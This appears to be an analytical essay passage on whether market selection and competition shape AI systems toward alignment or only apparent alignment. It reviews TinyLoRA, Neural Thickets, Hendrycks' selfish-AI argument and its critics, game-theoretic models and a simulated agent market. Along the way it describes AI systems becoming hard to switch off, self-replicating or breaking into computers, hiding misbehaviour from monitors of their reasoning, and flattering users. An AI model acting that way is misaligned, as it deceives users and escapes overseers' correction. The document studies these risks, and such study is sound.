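If a few well-chosen bits can transform a network's behaviour, 3.5 bits of market selection might matter more than they appear to in the table. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful change can be. Its method, TinyLoRA, freezes a network's weights and adds a correction that mixes the strongest patterns already in them. Training adjusts only the handful of numbers that control the mixture.

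Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) raised the score of a Qwen network with over 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems. Learning by imitating written solutions, also with 13 numbers, raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution mixes what matters with incidental details of wording, and the network has to store both. A reward depends only on what matters, so the rest averages out over many attempts.

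The 15-point gain probably overstates how much the method helps. In a later comparison, Morris and colleagues use a figure from an earlier study, in which the same network scored 88% on these problems before training. That comparison is better evidence because it covers six sets of problems, most of them harder. Adjusting thirteen numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from adjusting all the weights.

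Such a small change can hardly contain much mathematics, so the knowledge was probably in the network already, and the 13 numbers may have done little more than make it write longer answers. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama networks needed about ten times as many numbers to do equally well. The experiments covered only mathematics, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also used TinyLoRA for programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first trained a teacher network with no limit on the size of the change, then trained a student to match the teacher using only a small change. As *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* explains, the final change fits into a few kilobytes, which is small enough for researchers to prove a limit on how much worse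 the student will do on new problems than on its training problems.

But 208 bits is the size of the result, and finding it took much more information. Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time, so the 90,000 attempts gave up to 90,000 bits of reward. Buyers who wanted one exact setting of those 13 numbers would need 2²⁰⁸ finished versions to choose from. They would need far fewer if many settings worked, so the market's few bits are more useful when good versions are common.

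### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Gradient descent isn't selection in the strict sense, because it changes one network rather than a population. But selection among many slightly different networks moves their average in the same direction. Suppose we make a large number of copies of a network, change every weight in each copy by a small random amount with variance v, and let the copies multiply in proportion to their scores. By the Price equation, the average of each weight then changes by its covariance with the score, divided by the average score. For small changes, a copy's score rises by the sum of slope × change over all its weights. The changes are independent, so for any one weight only its own slope affects the covariance:

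change in average weight = v × slope / average score

A gradient step is also a constant times the slope. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) calls natural selection an algorithm for accumulating information, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes both natural selection and gradient descent with a single law.

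They differ enormously in cost, however. Gradient descent calculates every slope at once, while each copy in the population yields one score that mixes the effects of all its changes. With n copies and d weights, the direction we could infer from the scores has a correlation with the true one of about:

√(n / (n + d))

For ten copies of a network with a billion weights, that is 0.0001. The versions on sale are also not small random variations on one network, so buyers cannot expect even this much guidance.

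Selection's disadvantage is often smaller in practice, probably because only a few directions matter for any one task. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites an experiment on Atari games in which a method that relied on selection needed only 3 to 10 times as many examples as one that used gradients.

Selection can replace gradient descent after pretraining. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 random changes to the weights of pretrained networks, kept the 50 variants that scored best on a task, and had them vote on each answer. Keeping one variant in 100 is only 6.6 bits of selection. With the same amount of training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on networks with up to 8 billion weights, though the standard methods had only one answer per question. Without pretraining, the method scored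 almost nothing.

Later work attributes less of the improvement to selection. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar gains by adding fixed random biases to the network's preferences among tokens instead of changing its weights. They also tested voting without selection, in which a network answered each question many times and took the most common answer. On a number puzzle called Countdown, one network scored 66.6% by itself, 91.7% with Gan and Isola's method, and 92.1% with voting alone. Selection made more difference for weaker networks, because it removed the unreliable variants before the vote.

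Many of the winners were also just lucky. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) kept the best 20 of 300 random variants, or 3.9 bits of selection, and tested them again on new mathematics problems. The search found real improvements in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the chosen variants still beat the original.

The AI market also starts from well-trained networks, so a few bits of selection could be useful. But buyers choose from about 11 new frontier versions a year, whereas Gan and Isola had thousands of variants, and a buyer who picks a lucky version may not find out that it was lucky for months.

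### Slow selection over fast learning

Gwern gives a different reason why a small number of market bits might matter. In this account, the market is an outer process that keeps a faster inner one roughly on course. If a firm's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, its owner would make millions or billions of decisions and get one bit at the end, with no way to tell which decisions deserved the credit or the blame. Firms therefore use faster signals, such as daily users, to guide their decisions. These can be misleading, but a firm that follows a bad one for long enough runs out of money. Bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful form of feedback, but a firm cannot avoid it through persuasion.

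Google DeepMind used the same arrangement to train 30 AI agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned by reinforcement learning from points for things like capturing flags. An agent could collect plenty of points and still lose, for instance by neglecting its teammates. So after each set of matches, the researchers replaced agents that won less with copies of agents that won more. Each copy inherited, with small changes, the settings for how much each kind of point counted. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit of information, but selection on these results determined which rewards the faster reinforcement learning maximized.

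An AI vendor's choice of what to reward has a similar role. When Meta compared three weights on users' heart reactions, the choice took at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), yet the highest weight made the assistant noticeably more pleasing and less helpful. If customers moved to the vendor with the best setting, and that vendor kept using it, a bit or two of market selection would redirect millions of bits of training. The ratios in the table therefore don't show whether training or the market has more control over what AI systems are like.

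This is hard to apply to AI vendors. The 0.14 bits cover every difference between the vendors, including price and programming skill, so little of that selection can affect any one training decision. DeepMind also had 30 agents and could repeat the process after every set of matches, while the AI market has a few large vendors whose shares change slowly.

Gwern doubts that selection improves ordinary firms much, because they cannot copy themselves. A company's new division may have none of the old one's strengths. If firms could copy themselves as bacteria do, the descendants of one very efficient company would have taken over industry after industry. AI vendors can copy a model's weights, but not the judgement of the people who decided how to train it, and market selection can build on good decisions only if they persist.

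### Foresight instead of selection

Vendors may not need market selection to learn what to train for. They can ask customers what they want, watch what rivals sell and run A/B tests before they lose any business. A vendor that expects programmers to spend the most will train its next version for programming. Gwern calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because it can only compare products that somebody has already thought of. On this view, vendors direct training by predicting what customers will want, and customers' choices mostly confirm or correct those predictions.

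If selection mainly determined the industry's aims, those aims would change because vendors with the wrong ones shrank. If foresight mainly determined them, the same vendors would stay in business and change what they train for. The evidence so far fits foresight better. The leading vendors were the same in late 2026 as a year earlier, though they had replaced nearly all their best-selling versions, and in December 2025 OpenAI responded to its rivals' gains by changing its priorities.

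But much of this foresight is an attempt to predict what the market will select, so the 0.14 bits understate the market's influence, just as a count of accidents understates how much a cliff affects where people drive. That figure also leaves out what vendors learn from user feedback. Cursor's Tab feature alone, which handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, could supply more bits in a day than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning run.

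It still matters whether selection or foresight shapes the models, because a vendor with foresight can choose to accept fewer customers in return for a safer or more honest model, even though selection would then work against it. How many customers it would lose depends on what it gives up. A leading vendor that stopped releasing more capable versions would probably lose most of its share within a year, but Meta could have given up its extra hearts and lost almost nobody.

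## Does market selection favour AI that is aligned or AI that only appears so?

A vendor can make a safer model even if doing so loses customers, but it won't face that trade-off if customers prefer safer models. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will instead favour selfish AI, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others. The systems need not intend this, just as a cuckoo needs no plan to get other birds to raise its chicks.

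### From competition to selfish AI

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems differ, because buyers want them for different jobs and give them different goals and limits.
2. New systems resemble old ones. Even a vendor that trains new weights from scratch reuses data, designs and training methods.
3. Some systems spread faster than others because of their traits.
4. Competition weakens human control. A company that checks everything its AI does will lose to one that lets the AI get on with it.
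5. Without that control, selection favours selfish systems.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions, and the AI systems on the market meet them at least roughly. For the fourth, Hendrycks points to the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models picked up abilities nobody had planned. Each change made AI more capable and harder to inspect. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but developers still decide which systems to train and sell.

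For the fifth step, Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to drop the first, so the second spreads. Ordinary software that is hard to replace already has this advantage. An agent told never to break the law also has fewer ways to make money than one told not to get caught breaking it. A system can also spread by only appearing useful, for instance by telling people what they already believe. Hendrycks expects less scrupulous vendors to outcompete those that refuse to sell such systems.

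### Breeding dogs and breeding AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce and rarely breed from one that attacks them. People also decide which AI systems to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other systems in the wild. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness by default as long as the people choosing can look ahead.

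They do not claim that domesticated AI will be safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want the most lethal AI it can get. They also admit that competition can have unintended results, but deny that it has to make technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safe flights and governments set standards. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the investigation revealed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

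However, dog bites and plane crashes are hard to miss. Breeders could breed gentle dogs only because they found out which ones bit people. The comparison is therefore reassuring about AI that deletes a customer's files, but much less so about AI that gives subtly slanted advice.

Boudry and Friederich consider a system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfish aims. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Selection could produce selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good argument that this would happen. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but training could produce a hidden fault without selection, and the market could then spread it.

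Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger to society if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They compare this to domesticated animals that escape and choose their own mates. Such animals go feral, and selection then favours whatever helps them survive.

### How far away is feral AI?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on this danger in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want humans to have complete control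 over AI reproduction. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become capable of evolving.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes current AI development as breeding, which seems right for a market in which vendors choose what to release. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks on average. A vendor that tests it on 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail badly about 100 times a day.

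Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged only what they could see, and knew nothing about genes. He also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That is hard to reconcile with how vendors choose versions. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o partly because the users who tried it liked it, so telling people what they wanted to hear did affect which weights spread. This does not give GPT-4o a drive to survive, which is Boudry's main point, but a system can mislead its users without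 such a drive. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### How accurate must the rewards be?

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a mathematical model. Cowen asked for a model in which people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and can set terms that reward AI for good work, as employers do with staff. Both mechanisms give people some control over which systems spread, but a system can please someone without serving them well.

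Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, provide a model of roughly this kind. An aligned system spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on its own growth. People try to reward the aligned systems, and a reward raises a system's growth by B. An aligned system gets the reward with probability s, and a self-directed one gets it by mistake with probability 1 − s. If a self-directed system with no reward has a growth factor of 1, then on average:

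aligned system: 1 − c + sB

self-directed system: 1 + (1 − s)B

The aligned system grows at least as fast if:

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Suppose alignment uses 10% of a system's resources and a reward adds 30% to its growth. If s is the probability that people correctly judge whether a system is aligned, selection favours aligned systems only if 2s − 1 is at least a third, so people must be right at least two thirds of the time. If they do no better than chance, no reward is large enough. Aligned systems gain no advantage from making society richer and so increasing spending on AI in general, because self-directed systems benefit equally.

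Lo and Zhao also find that alignment can survive without ordinary rewards, as a kind of insurance. Copies of one system share weights and equipment, so a single failure can hit them all, and people may prefer to restore the systems that have helped them. Suppose such a failure has a 2% chance of happening in each generation, alignment still costs 10%, and systems cannot restore themselves. If people always restore the right systems, selection favours spending 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of activity on helping them. As people's judgement gets worse, this share falls, and it reaches zero when their accuracy is:

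(0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02) / (0.98 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.02) ≈ 86%

Insurance of this kind probably matters little in today's market, because vendors restore their own systems after a failure whether or not those systems served the public well. The condition for rewards is more relevant. But Lo and Zhao assume that alignment is costly, so we cannot use their model to estimate how costly it is.

Harsher penalties do not necessarily fix the problem, because if the people evaluating AI can be fooled, a heavy penalty makes fooling them more worthwhile. Lo and Zhao mention an experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Careful evaluation also takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, each person is tempted to leave it to others.

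### When rival vendors' biases cancel out

Competition can sometimes produce good advice even when no single vendor shares the user's interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves this for users whose interests are close to some weighted average of the vendors' interests, up to an additive constant.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between drug A and drug B for each patient. Two vendors sell AI systems that know which drug is right. Each vendor cares somewhat about the patient, but gets 2 extra points whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug:

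| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's score | Vendor A's score | Vendor B's score | Vendors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Vendor A wants every patient to get drug A, and vendor B wants every patient to get drug B. But the average of their scores is always the doctor's score plus 1, so the condition holds.

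Now suppose that half the patients need each drug, and that the doctor tries both systems and chooses whichever gives better results. If every patient gets the right drug, each vendor scores 2 on average. If some patients get the wrong one, the vendors' average falls below 2, so at least one vendor scores less than 2. That vendor can raise its score to 2 by offering a completely honest system, which the doctor will choose. The market therefore settles only when the doctor gets honest advice.

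Under further conditions, the paper proves similar results for users who consult every system before deciding, including users who don't always pick the best option.

The argument fails if the vendors share a bias. Suppose 60% of patients need a drug and the rest need only sleep. Both vendors get 1 point when the doctor chooses the right treatment, plus 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes the drug. If the systems reveal nothing, the doctor's best policy is to prescribe for everyone, which is right 60% of the time, so each vendor averages 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 points per patient. With honest advice, each would average 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. Neither vendor gains by being honest, and no weighted average of their interests removes the bias.

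AI vendors may favour different products or different politics, and competition could cancel out these biases. But vendors also share some biases. They all want users to keep coming back, and nearly all their models flatter people.

Some faults are accidents of training, and the paper suggests that these should cancel out too if there are enough vendors. If four vendors have equally large and unrelated faults, a plain average of the four has a typical fault half as large as a single system's. But leading models make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two vendors' faults were 0.5, the average of four would have a typical fault 79% as large as a single system's (√(0.5 + 0.5/4)), and adding more vendors could not reduce it below about 71%.

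The researchers also tested whether a mix of AI systems matches people better than any one system does. For judgements about 1,000 ethical scenarios and for film ratings, they made up to 100 artificial personas by rewording one prompt. The best mix came substantially closer to the target than the best persona. Only the size of this improvement is informative, because a mix can put all its weight on the best persona and so never has to do worse. The personas were also meant to scatter around the target, which makes it easier for their errors to cancel out. A more realistic test used opinion surveys to compare real people's answers with those of existing language models. A mix again came closer than any single model on a wide range of questions, though matching someone's survey answers is different from acting in their interests.

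### One system for everyone, or one for each user

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things. If vendors can offer each user a different system, and a version of the condition holds for each user separately, each user does about as well as they would with an aligned system that has only the information all the vendors have.

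This can fail if each vendor has to offer everyone the same system. A vendor may hold back useful information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which users learn essentially nothing of value. They can rule out such cases under a stronger condition, that some vendors' interests are weighted sums of the users' interests. When they treated demographic groups as users and language models as vendors, the stronger condition fitted the survey data with errors about 40% larger than the weaker one.

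In this theory, personalization helps because every user can judge how well each system serves them. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the users who rewarded harmful encouragement preferred the system that was worse for them, so competition for their business would not have protected them.

The doctor's case depends on the same assumption. The honest vendor wins the doctor's business only because the doctor can see that patients treated with its system recover. If recovery were too slow or uncertain to observe, an honest system would attract no more business than a biased one.

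### Two systems that look alike

Suppose one vendor's system is aligned and its rival's only appears to be, but buyers cannot tell them apart by behaviour, price or anything else. The market then favours neither, as is the case with any trait that buyers cannot observe, and the proportion of aligned AI depends on how well the vendors' training works.

In practice, the two systems will probably differ in cost or performance. Suppose a vendor skips some alignment work and cuts its price by 5%. Zhang and colleagues' formula for OpenRouter predicts that its system would get only about 4% more use (0.95^−0.69 ≈ 1.036). If the vendor instead put that effort into capability and raised it by a tenth of a standard deviation, use would rise by about 32% (e^0.274). Competition therefore threatens alignment more when alignment work takes researchers and computing power away from capability than when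 it only adds to the price. Selection also favours the less aligned system if people find it more pleasant, as they may if it flatters them.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly market selection can go when buyers pay for the wrong thing. In the experiment, populations of 20 AI agents did arithmetic for money. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. The agents never learned the rules or how well they were doing.

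In one market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. Their output fell by about half, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell because agents that worked through the problem wrote more and went bankrupt sooner, even though wrong answers were never rewarded.

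Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which agents died and reproduced at random. Accuracy there rose to 67%, which could have been due to chance or the rewording. Selection may therefore not account for the whole rise to 94%, but it clearly caused the fall to 10%. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task. Few real customers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they might keep paying for bad legal or medical advice that they cannot check.

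Selection favours aligned AI when alignment improves something buyers notice. For example, a programming agent that follows instructions and admits when it is stuck saves its users time. Cowen is therefore right that people will spread systems that serve them well in ways like these.

Many faults emerge only later, when few customers may still be using the version responsible. A scandal can then hurt the vendor only if buyers expect its newer versions to have the same fault. Passengers judge airlines this way, assuming that a company with poor security on one flight has poor security on others. AI buyers would have to reason the same way about a vendor's training methods, which vendors mostly keep private.
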